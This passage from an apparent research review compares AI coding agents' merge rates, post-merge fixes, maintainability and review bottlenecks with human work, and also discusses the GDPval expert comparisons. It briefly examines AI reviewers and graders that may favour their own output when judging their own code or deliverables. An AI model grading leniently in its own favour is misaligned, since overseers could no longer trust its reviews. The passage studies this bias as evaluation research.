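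According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies an agent's work by its bot account, labels from the agent's platform, or notes in the record of the change, so it misses code that a developer wrote with an agent and submitted without any of these traces. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in the subset, so any overall merge rate depends heavily on Codex's merge rate.

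*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 pull requests that restructure Python code without changing what it does. Developers merged 322 of them (73.5%) and closed 84. The other 32 were presumably still open. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) found that developers merged 238 of 387 changes (61.4%) to build files, the scripts that compile and package software. The merge rate was about the same for agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, where *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected.

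*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers rejected 46.4% of 3,225 bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. The study excludes Codex because the Codex label does not show how much of a fix Codex wrote. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. Developers accepted maintenance work more often than new features and bug fixes, and they accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes.

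Copilot's lower acceptance rate doesn't show that its code was about half as good as Codex's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same dataset and gives Copilot a rate of 68.0%, which is 23 points higher, but it counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences. AIDev's Copilot data start only 11 weeks before the cutoff, so many of Copilot's pull requests may still have been waiting for a decision. If the lower rate counts those as not accepted, that would explain part of the difference.

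Neither the refactoring study nor the build study has a human comparison group. AIDev includes 6,618 human pull requests, but *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) notes that the dataset lacks their comments, reviews and edit histories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which popular projects accepted agent pull requests less often than human ones. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of the pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human-written ones.

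Dividing the first rate by the second, as METR does with its golden baseline, gives 92%. The equivalent figure for test-passing patches in METR's study is about 57%. Claude Code's work in real projects either was far better than the benchmark patches or faced an easier test.

### Why a merge is easier to get

People choose which tasks to give an agent. A maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot presumably thinks Copilot has a fair chance of resolving it. In METR's study, by contrast, the agents attempted every issue in the sample.

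Developers can also discard bad work before anyone else sees it. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 100 issues. The tests pass on 56, and a strict maintainer would accept 28 of those patches. The developer throws away the 44 failures, notices that 14 of the passing patches are poor, and submits the other 42. If the maintainer accepts the 28 good ones, the merge rate is

28 / 42 = 67%

although the maintainer would have rejected half of the passing patches and 72% of the agent's attempts. The numbers are invented, but they show that a merge rate like those in AIDev is compatible with METR's result.

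The developer who submits a change may also merge it. In Hua's sample of real pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves. AIDev's subset contains only 28,875 formal reviews for 33,596 pull requests, so at least 14% had no formal review. The true share must be higher because some pull requests had several reviews. The subset does not directly show whether authors merged their own pull requests.

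Many of the changes are also simple. Ghammam and Almukhtar inspected 100 of the build files in which a scanning program had found no problems, and most of the edits were version updates or other minor changes. Much of the refactoring was renaming things or removing unused imports. A reviewer has less to object to in a new version number than in a bug fix of the same length. Small size alone cannot explain the high merge rates, since the golden patches in METR's study averaged only about 17 lines.

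Developers merged most of the build changes as soon as the automated checks had passed, often with just the comment "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Of the 322 merged refactoring pull requests, 129 (40%) introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A project as strict as stdlib would have sent such changes back. But most of the warnings were about minor matters such as long lines, which a developer who wants the change may reasonably ignore.

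A low merge rate can mislead too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejected pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. An abandoned pull request may contain good code. According to *VeeReview* (2026), the study of rejected fixes sorted 306 cases into 14 reasons, some of which concern the relevance of the change or problems with the agent's provider.

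### Revision before the merge

In an ordinary project, unlike in METR's study, the author can revise a pull request after reviewers comment. The Claude Code study measured how often this happens by checking whether each merged pull request was edited after it was first submitted. Among merged human pull requests, 58.5% had no later edits. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites the study's finding that 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests needed additional changes, which means 54.9% did not. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

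These figures give a lower bound on how many first drafts were acceptable. If the projects would have rejected every pull request that its author later revised, the acceptance rates would have been

- 0.838 × 0.549 = 46% for Claude Code
- 0.910 × 0.585 = 53% for people.

The true rates are probably higher, because a project might have accepted some of the drafts without revision. Revision may therefore account for up to 38 points of each merge rate. But it doesn't explain much of why Claude Code did almost as well as people, since its rate is 86% of the human rate even on this strict count. The choice of tasks and the leniency of reviewers are better explanations.

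The revisions were often large. In the median revised pull request, the number of changed lines grew by 94.3% for Claude Code and 121.1% for people. It is less clear whether people or agents made these revisions. Some reviewers of build changes gave the agent a new prompt instead of editing the code themselves. Li and colleagues give an example of Copilot making a further edit in response to a reviewer's comment, but note that not all agents could do this at the time.

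These studies don't show how often feedback turns rejected work into accepted work. The revision figures cover only pull requests that projects eventually merged, so they leave out every case where revision failed. Neither METR nor these studies ran a direct test, in which the agent would receive the reviewer's comments and the same reviewer would judge its second version.

### More code and slower reviews in 718 firms

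Merge rates also do not show whether agents help a company finish more work. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, with about 300 million events that include code changes on GitHub, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, and calendar entries. Jellyfish also records which firms use Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

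The firms adopted agents at different times, which allows a comparison that economists call staggered difference-in-differences. For example, if firms that adopt agents in June open 30% more pull requests by December, and firms still without agents open 7% more over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption is 23 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take longer at some firms than others for reasons unrelated to growth. A firm that changes its review rules when it adopts agents would still distort the comparison.

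After adopting agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. They resolved only slightly more Jira issues, and the increase was not statistically significant. Firms mark an issue as resolved once they have deployed the code, so a resolved issue is closer to finished work than a merged pull request is. The estimates rule out an increase in resolved issues above 12%, but not a smaller one.

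Two other explanations for the flat output seem less likely. Agents might have led firms to take on bigger issues, in which case a count of issues would understate the work done. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Firms might also have used the extra productivity to cut staff. The study found no significant change in engineering employment, but the estimate is imprecise and rules out only a decline of more than 13.8%.

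Chen and Stratton blame code review for the bottleneck. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, average review time rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. It also reports that comments per pull request rose by 35%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly.

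The increase in requests for changes offsets most of the extra volume. Suppose a firm opened 100 pull requests a month before it adopted agents, and reviewers requested changes on 13 of them and none on the other 87. After adoption, the firm opens 123 and reviewers request changes on 31. That leaves 92 with no changes requested, only about 6% more than before. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages from many different firms, but it is consistent with output that barely grew.

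Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, using newer data and a somewhat different set of firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
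| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the range given by the August version's margin of error. That margin covers only chance variation within one set of data, not the effect of adding five months and changing the sample. The later months may also include better agents, or firms that had learned to use them. Given the new estimate, "no more finished work" is too strong a summary, though both versions show output growing much less than code.

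*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found a similar drop-off among individual developers. It compared GitHub developers before and after they started using AI tools. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI had cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to the code) by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Pipeline Mag puts the increase in software releases at 30%. Not all of these developers worked under a company's approval rules, so such rules probably don't fully explain why output grew so much less than code.

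### Worse drafts, more volume or stricter rules

The extra volume would be enough to lengthen the queue for review. Firms cannot easily add reviewers, because most reviews need someone who knows the code. Woodruff reports that the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who had to wait for the one senior colleague who could approve changes. That colleague looked at the work about once a week.

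But volume does not explain why reviewers request changes on twice as large a share of pull requests, since overloaded reviewers would, if anything, let more through. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Higher volume would explain the longer wait much better than the longer review.

Worse drafts would explain both the longer reviews and the extra requests. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. Jellyfish reported that code quality did not seem to suffer in a preliminary version of the study, which covered 500 companies. The drafts could still be worse, since reviewers may catch the faults before the code is merged.

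Stricter rules could have the same effects even if the drafts did not change. The junior engineer's company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages. Woodruff points out that this is one anecdote from 21 interviews, so it does not show how common such rules are. The rules would not have to be formal, since reviewers who distrust AI-written code may look harder at everything.

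By a rough calculation, worse drafts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If agents wrote half of a firm's pull requests after adoption, and reviewers still requested changes on 13% of the human half, they would have to request changes on 37% of the agents' half to bring the average to 25%. That is almost three times the human rate. In the open-source study of Claude Code, authors revised 45% of merged agent pull requests and 42% of human ones, a much smaller difference. The two studies measure revision differently, and companies may delegate harder work. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that reviewers became stricter with all code, or that agents wrote much more than half of the pull requests.

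AI review tools may have contributed to the rise in comments. According to Pipeline Mag, they wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes these, and the firms had no such tools before adoption, the number of human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%:

1.35 × (1 − 0.233) = 1.04

The tools appeared on 10.8% of pull requests, so even if they had requested changes every time, they would not have produced the 12-point rise in requests for changes.

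The published figures are averages for whole firms, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributes. Comparing agent-written and human-written pull requests handled by the same reviewers would help. If requests for changes rose only on the agents' work, either the drafts were worse or reviewers were singling out AI code. A blind review like METR's could distinguish between these two explanations.

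### When AI reviews the code

Companies have responded to the bottleneck by moving people into review. The November version estimates that firms' coding labour fell by 22.7% and their review labour rose by 43.4%. About 79% of the firms have also adopted AI review tools, although people still do most of the reviewing.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched GitHub for agent pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. They identified 2.8 million agent pull requests in data from January 2024 to April 2026, and 248,641 of these (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 by the third quarter. The real numbers are higher, because the method detects only tools that leave a recognisable signature.

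In 84% of these cases, the same product both wrote and reviewed the code. This could be a problem if a model overlooks the kinds of mistake it tends to make, or favours its own style, as some AI graders do. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found no obvious sign of leniency. Three of the four products they compared left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products, although the difference came mostly from a few pull requests with very many comments. The number of comments is also weak evidence of whether the reviews identify the right problems.

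Developers ignore much of what AI reviewers write. In Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, people responded to 56% of the AI reviews, and only 18% of the reviews seemed to lead to a change in the code. Jellyfish used language models to judge this from comments and later edits, so the figures are approximate. The comments may have been wrong or trivial, or developers may not have read them. Either way, an AI review on a pull request is weak evidence that anyone checked the code more carefully.

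Some companies rely much more heavily on AI review. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes a software platform that A Place for Mom built with agents from the start. Over ten months, the team opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 (81%), with the help of several agents that ran a ten-stage review process. This merge rate is higher than the 73.5% for Python refactoring, but the two are hardly comparable because the company's own agents did part of the checking, and the reviewers and authors worked for the same team.

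Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. In their simulation, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A company could try to speed up review with smaller changes and tools that help people understand code faster, or it could let a model approve another model's work. Woodruff worries that both would reduce the time to approval, so a manager who watched only that number could not tell which approach the company had used.

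A rising merge rate would also be ambiguous evidence of AI progress, because agents may be writing better code or people may be reading less of it before they merge. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by recording whether a person approved each change and whether that person had delegated the task to the agent. To find out whether the code itself had become more acceptable, they would still need people to review a sample under fixed conditions, without knowing who wrote it.

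## What happens to agent code after it is accepted

Reviewers can miss faults in code they accept, or reject code over problems that matter little. Researchers have looked for the first error by following merged code in real projects. If merged agent code needs more repairs than merged human code, reviewers are probably letting faults through. Evidence on the second error comes mostly from experiments in which agents extend earlier code. If the code reviewers object to causes no more trouble than the code they like, some of their rejections matter less than METR's results suggest.

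### Later fixes to merged pull requests

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset and 5,044 merged human ones from the same repositories. For each, they searched the next 30 days for a merged pull request labeled "fix" that edited at least one of the same files. This overlap is often a coincidence in busy files, so they also checked whether the later change corrected something the earlier one had introduced. Two people judged 50 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A person then rechecked a sample and confirmed 90% of the fixes the model had identified in it.

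Only 2,012 agent merges and 4,063 human merges fell in the same months and had a full 30 days of follow-up. A verified fix followed 74 of the agent merges (3.7%) and 95 of the human ones (2.3%). When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges within the same repository, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Odds are the number of merges with a fix divided by the number without one:

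- agents: 74 / 1,938 = 0.038
- people: 95 / 3,968 = 0.024

The ratio of these odds is 1.60, and the ratio of the two percentages is 1.57. The two ratios are close because fixes are rare, but they differ a lot for common events. If half of all human merges needed a fix, the human odds would be 1. Odds 1.62 times as high would then mean a probability of 1.62 / 2.62 = 62%, only 1.24 times the human probability.

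The difference amounts to about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges. The true rates are higher for both groups, since the search misses fixes that were made after 30 days or changed only other files.

The agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges, and people opened 27.4%. In many of the agent's cases, a developer may have found the fault and asked the agent to repair it, so the figure doesn't show that agents notice their own mistakes.

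Merged agent pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be fixed later. Among those in the same repository that changed the same number of files, a pull request with ten times as much recorded review activity had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Hard changes probably attract both comments and bugs, so this is not evidence that reviewers had identified the fault that someone later fixed.

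### Why the agents' rankings disagree

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared the same five agents over 90 days and counted reverts, which undo an earlier change. The two studies' results differ most for Codex, which had the highest rate of later fixes in the other study and the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's.

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
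|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

People's pull requests had a revert rate of 11.5%, so Codex did much better than people on this measure and Devin somewhat worse. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people.

The revert rates are hard to trust as a measure of bad merges. Kraishan counted any later commit that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message that looked like a revert, so some of these commits must have undone a different change. The Codex comparison is further weakened because the human sample comes from 810 repositories, and at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests come from others, where standards and habits may differ.

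Kraishan also measured churn, the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines that the pull request changed. Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for people. But its median pull request was also more than nine times as large, at 495 changed lines against 52. Dividing by that larger size would produce nearly all of the difference even if Claude Code's files had as many follow-up commits as anyone else's.

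### How long agent code survives

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed each line of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 until someone changed or deleted it. Later commits changed agent lines at about the same rate as human lines (an estimated 11% higher, with an uncertainty range from 15% lower to 45% higher). The reasons for the changes differed, though, with corrective commits changing agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines (uncertainty range 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits alone had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

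In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much survival results depend on the method. They ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, each with a defensible set of methodological choices.

Whether developers changed Devin's code more or less than human-written code depended on how the code was weighted. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and hardly anyone edited them afterwards. When every line counted equally, developers changed Devin's code at a rate 10% below the human rate. The rate was 19% above the human rate when every pull request counted equally, and 56% above when every block of consecutive lines counted equally.

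How uncertainty was calculated mattered even more. A single commit often changes hundreds of lines in one repository, so those lines are not independent evidence. When they were treated as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across repositories. That fell to three once Rahman and colleagues allowed for the grouping, about as many as they got by shuffling the labels at random. No analysis within repositories found a difference, but only 31 repositories had both Devin's and human code, so even a doubling of the rate at which code changed could have gone unnoticed.

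The results for the other four agents, which came mostly from Copilot, were more consistent. In 42 of 44 analyses, their code had a longer estimated survival than human code, though many of the differences were not significant. Long survival doesn't necessarily mean that code works, because code can also last when nobody uses it or dares to change it.

Corrective changes are a better sign of faults, but researchers have to decide which commits count as corrective. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, they found 32% less corrective maintenance in agent code than in human code when they classified commits by keywords in the commit messages, and 37% more when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant. The language models' labels matched human labels much better than these keyword rules did, so the second figure deserves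 more weight. It is also close to Xia and Miller's own estimate and to the 1.6-fold difference in verified fixes. Agent code merged in 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more bug fixes than human code, but no single study establishes this firmly.

Rahman and colleagues also found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. This is compatible with agents opening most of the fixes to their own merged code, because most modifications extend the code, adapt it to other changes or tidy it up rather than fix it.

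### Faults that review lets through

Many agent pull requests get little review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% had no recorded human review. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, agent-written lines were later changed more often relative to human-written lines. The increase was about 6% for every 10 percentage points in that share. This is weak evidence that review catches faults, because the measure counts all changes, not only fixes, and the six project characteristics they tested explain just 6% of the variation between projects.

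A company that greatly increased its output provides contrary evidence. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. They nearly did so by April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat.

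The comments that reviewers stopped making may therefore have prevented few faults that would have led to a revert or a quick fix. Or they may have prevented more, and better models and the company's automated reviewers made up for the loss. Even at a flat rate, twice as many pull requests means about twice as many reverts and fixes for each engineer.

Studies of merged code include only pull requests that someone accepted, so they cannot show what would have happened to the rejected ones if they had been merged. Researchers need to build on code that reviewers dislike to find out whether it is harder to work with.

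### Agents that extend human or agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a framework that turns one benchmark task into two. It deletes the bodies of the functions involved in the task and asks an agent to write them again from a description. It keeps the new code only if that code passes every test the original passed and does not already solve the benchmark's issue. The same model then attempts that issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human original.

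Patel and colleagues ran four models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks. The largest drop on any benchmark was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some published differences reflect very few tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench, for instance, is one task out of 16. Converting the percentages to task counts and adding them across the four benchmarks makes the results less sensitive to single tasks.

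| Model | Solved from human code (of 406) | Solved from its own code (of 406) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

Three of the four models did worse on their own code than on the human code, although both had passed the same tests. The human versions of these popular projects were probably in the models' training data, so memorization may explain part of the difference. In the contamination study described earlier, disguising such projects lowered pass rates. Rewriting a few functions disguises a project much less, but it also makes memorized solutions fit less well.

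*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once after the developers' earlier changes and once after its own. It never sees the tests that decide whether it succeeded, and nobody rejects its failed attempts, so its mistakes stay in the code.

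They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All ten combinations solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work, with an average drop of 5.6 points over 1,996 paired attempts. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs does not explain the drop.

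If success also requires that the tests from earlier tasks still pass, the drop grows to 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then grouped the attempts by whether the agent's starting code already failed some of those earlier tests.

| State of the agent's starting code | Paired attempts | Change in new tasks solved | Change if earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
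| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

Much of the 21.9-point drop follows from the definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair a fault it was not told about in order to succeed. The 7.6-point drop does not have this problem and, weighted by the number of attempts, accounts for about nine-tenths of the overall loss on new tasks. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

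A fault in an agent's earlier code can cause it to fail a later task, as happened in one sequence of tasks on unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. The agent was asked to add a function that accepts text as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file, but the agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and failed the tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but copied its earlier method and failed again when it started from its own.

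A review should prevent most of these inherited faults. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task, and no maintainer would merge that. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, though some of these may reflect unfair tests like the one that required a helper called `get_annotation`. However, the share of new tasks that agents solved was also 4.4 points lower when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results. SWE-Maintain therefore resembles a project that merges everything more than one with careful maintainers.

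CodeThread and SWE-Maintain conflict less than they seem to. CodeThread found a loss even when the starting code passed its tests, but its average loss on bug fixes was about 4 points, which is near the edge of SWE-Maintain's uncertainty range for passing code on new tasks (from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1). CodeThread also makes the agent rewrite the functions that the next issue concerns, whereas more than a quarter of SWE-Maintain's later tasks are independent of the earlier ones.

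### What complexity and size fail to predict

Developers often judge maintainability with static metrics, which measure code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every `if` adds to it. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nested conditions. Other metrics count statements or the symbols in them.

None of these measures of the starting code helped to explain the losses in CodeThread. Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which a model solved the issue from only one of the two versions of the code. The clearest warning sign in the agent's first change was that it checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human one. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value where the human one raised an error. When the two differed in this way, the odds that the model succeeded only from the human version were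 1.83 times as high. An AI grader could trace the later failure to this difference in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

Handling errors differently from the original function is a change in behaviour, and the existing tests did not cover it. In both experiments, therefore, the identifiable problems came from what the code did, not from how complicated it looked.

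Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how far they strayed from the files the developers had edited. None predicted when passing agent code would hinder the next task, but the analysis included only 36 such cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

A much larger comparison suggests why complexity is a poor guide. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had three families of models rewrite 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from their descriptions. The AI versions had about half the length and cyclomatic complexity of the originals. Low complexity is usually taken as a sign that code is easy to maintain, but it can result either from good design or from leaving out error handling and unusual cases. After accounting for size, Improta and colleagues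 found that complexity was a weak indicator of which functions had defects or security weaknesses.

Studies that use programs to scan code for suspicious patterns are no more conclusive. Xia and Miller found 14% more security warnings per line in agent code than in human code, while Kraishan found at least one such warning in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, a 2026 study of 1,210 merged agent bug fixes, most of the new warnings were for code smells, patterns that often make code harder to change. Differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change. Reviewers clearly let such patterns through, but a warning does not necessarily mean the code is faulty, and the SWE-Maintain results give little reason to expect most of these patterns to cause trouble soon.

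### Whether style objections matter

This evidence may mean that reviewers worry too much about style. Pan and colleagues go furthest, advising teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agent code for style. An older experiment with human programmers also supports this reading. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a Java application with or without an AI assistant, then had other developers extend the results by hand. The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the first developers had used AI. The experiment took place in late 2024, when people still directed most of what the AI wrote, so its results may not apply to code that an agent writes alone.

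GPT-5's results can be compared more directly with reviewers' opinions. Its code quality was weaker than that of the Anthropic models in METR's study, yet in CodeThread it lost nothing by building on its own code, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 6.2 points. If the maintainers' objections predicted trouble for the next agent, GPT-5 should have lost more than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models with one run per task, and the maintainers judged different patches from those in CodeThread.

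The experiments may instead be too short, and the metrics too crude, to detect what reviewers care about. The duplicated formatting code in the `price_text` example would score well on every static metric, and it causes trouble only when a developer changes one copy but not the other. An experiment that ends after one or two more tasks will rarely reach that point. The median change in SWE-Maintain was also only 17 lines long, which leaves little room for a bad design to cause problems.

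One SWE-Maintain sequence suggests how such a delayed problem might look. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file included newer code from the project's history that relied on the shared names, and the agent's version crashed. A reviewer could reasonably have objected to the narrow repair in the first task. The example is a little unfair to the agent, though, because anyone adding the newer code to the agent's version would have noticed the missing names at once.

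The evidence supports the first reading for the next task or two but doesn't settle the longer term. Wrong behaviour that tests and review miss is the best-documented harm from agent code. The harm from poor style is either small or slow to appear. If it is small, the rejections that METR's maintainers based on quality alone overstate how much of the agents' work is unusable. Researchers could test this by having agents and people make a long series of changes on top of working patches that the maintainers have already judged, some accepted and some rejected for quality.

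## Documents, professional deliverables and research judged by experts

Software tests miss a lot about a patch, but they run the code. Automated checks on a revenue forecast, a floor plan or a research paper have no equivalent, and usually rely on a rubric, a format check (of file types or page limits, for example) or an AI grader. Researchers have to ask experts to find out how often these checks pass unacceptable work. The results depend heavily on whether researchers ask which of two documents is better or whether a client would accept the work.

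### Blind comparisons with a professional's work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of assignments from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Experienced professionals based the assignments on their own work, and each assignment comes with a deliverable that a professional produced, such as a report or a slide deck. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested seven models on 220 of these assignments, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

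Another professional from the same occupation then read the request and ranked the unlabelled model and human deliverables against each other. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

Better instructions could have prevented some of the models' losses. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%. GPT-5 also did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to less than half their length, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

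### An AI grader for the same comparisons

Since expert comparisons are slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an experimental AI grader from GPT-5. It compares the same pairs of deliverables and picks one or calls a tie. Two judges score 1 if they reach the same verdict, 0 if they prefer different deliverables, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and professionals, and 70.8% among professionals.

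The grader achieves only about three-quarters as much agreement beyond chance as the professionals do, although their scores are 5.1 points apart. A coin flip would score 50% on this measure, and the grader scores 15.7 points above that, compared with 20.8 for the professionals.

The automated grader is also least reliable for the models that OpenAI would most want to track. It agreed with the professionals most often on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so a grader that always picked the human deliverable would have agreed with the professionals most of the time. The grader agreed with them less often on OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 assignments because the grader had trouble with them, for instance because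 it had no internet access or could not run the required programming language.

### A better document may still be unacceptable

A document that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI asked other professionals to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human versions, and they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new judge preferred the model's version.

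GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unusable, the unusable share of all its deliverables was at most

0.61 × 0.29 = 18%

The other 82% would have been usable if every deliverable that won or tied was good enough. That assumption is generous, because a model can beat a poor human deliverable.

The time the model saves depends heavily on the standard for accepting its work. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as a professional. But reviewing one took 109 minutes on average, and OpenAI's estimate assumes that the professional redoes the whole assignment whenever the human version would have been judged better. On that assumption, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. If the professional redid only the 18% of deliverables that were unusable, the same formula would give about 2.2 times.

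Later automated versions of the benchmark dropped the comparison with human work. One of these is GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the models work as agents with a command line and a web browser. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the outputs of two models at a time and the results were converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1399, so GPT-5.2 should win about 54% of their comparisons.

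Neither rating shows whether a client could have used the work. Version 2.1 replaces the single judge with a panel, which should make any one judge's bias matter less. But the scale still has no human reference point, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* anchors the scale by giving another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600.

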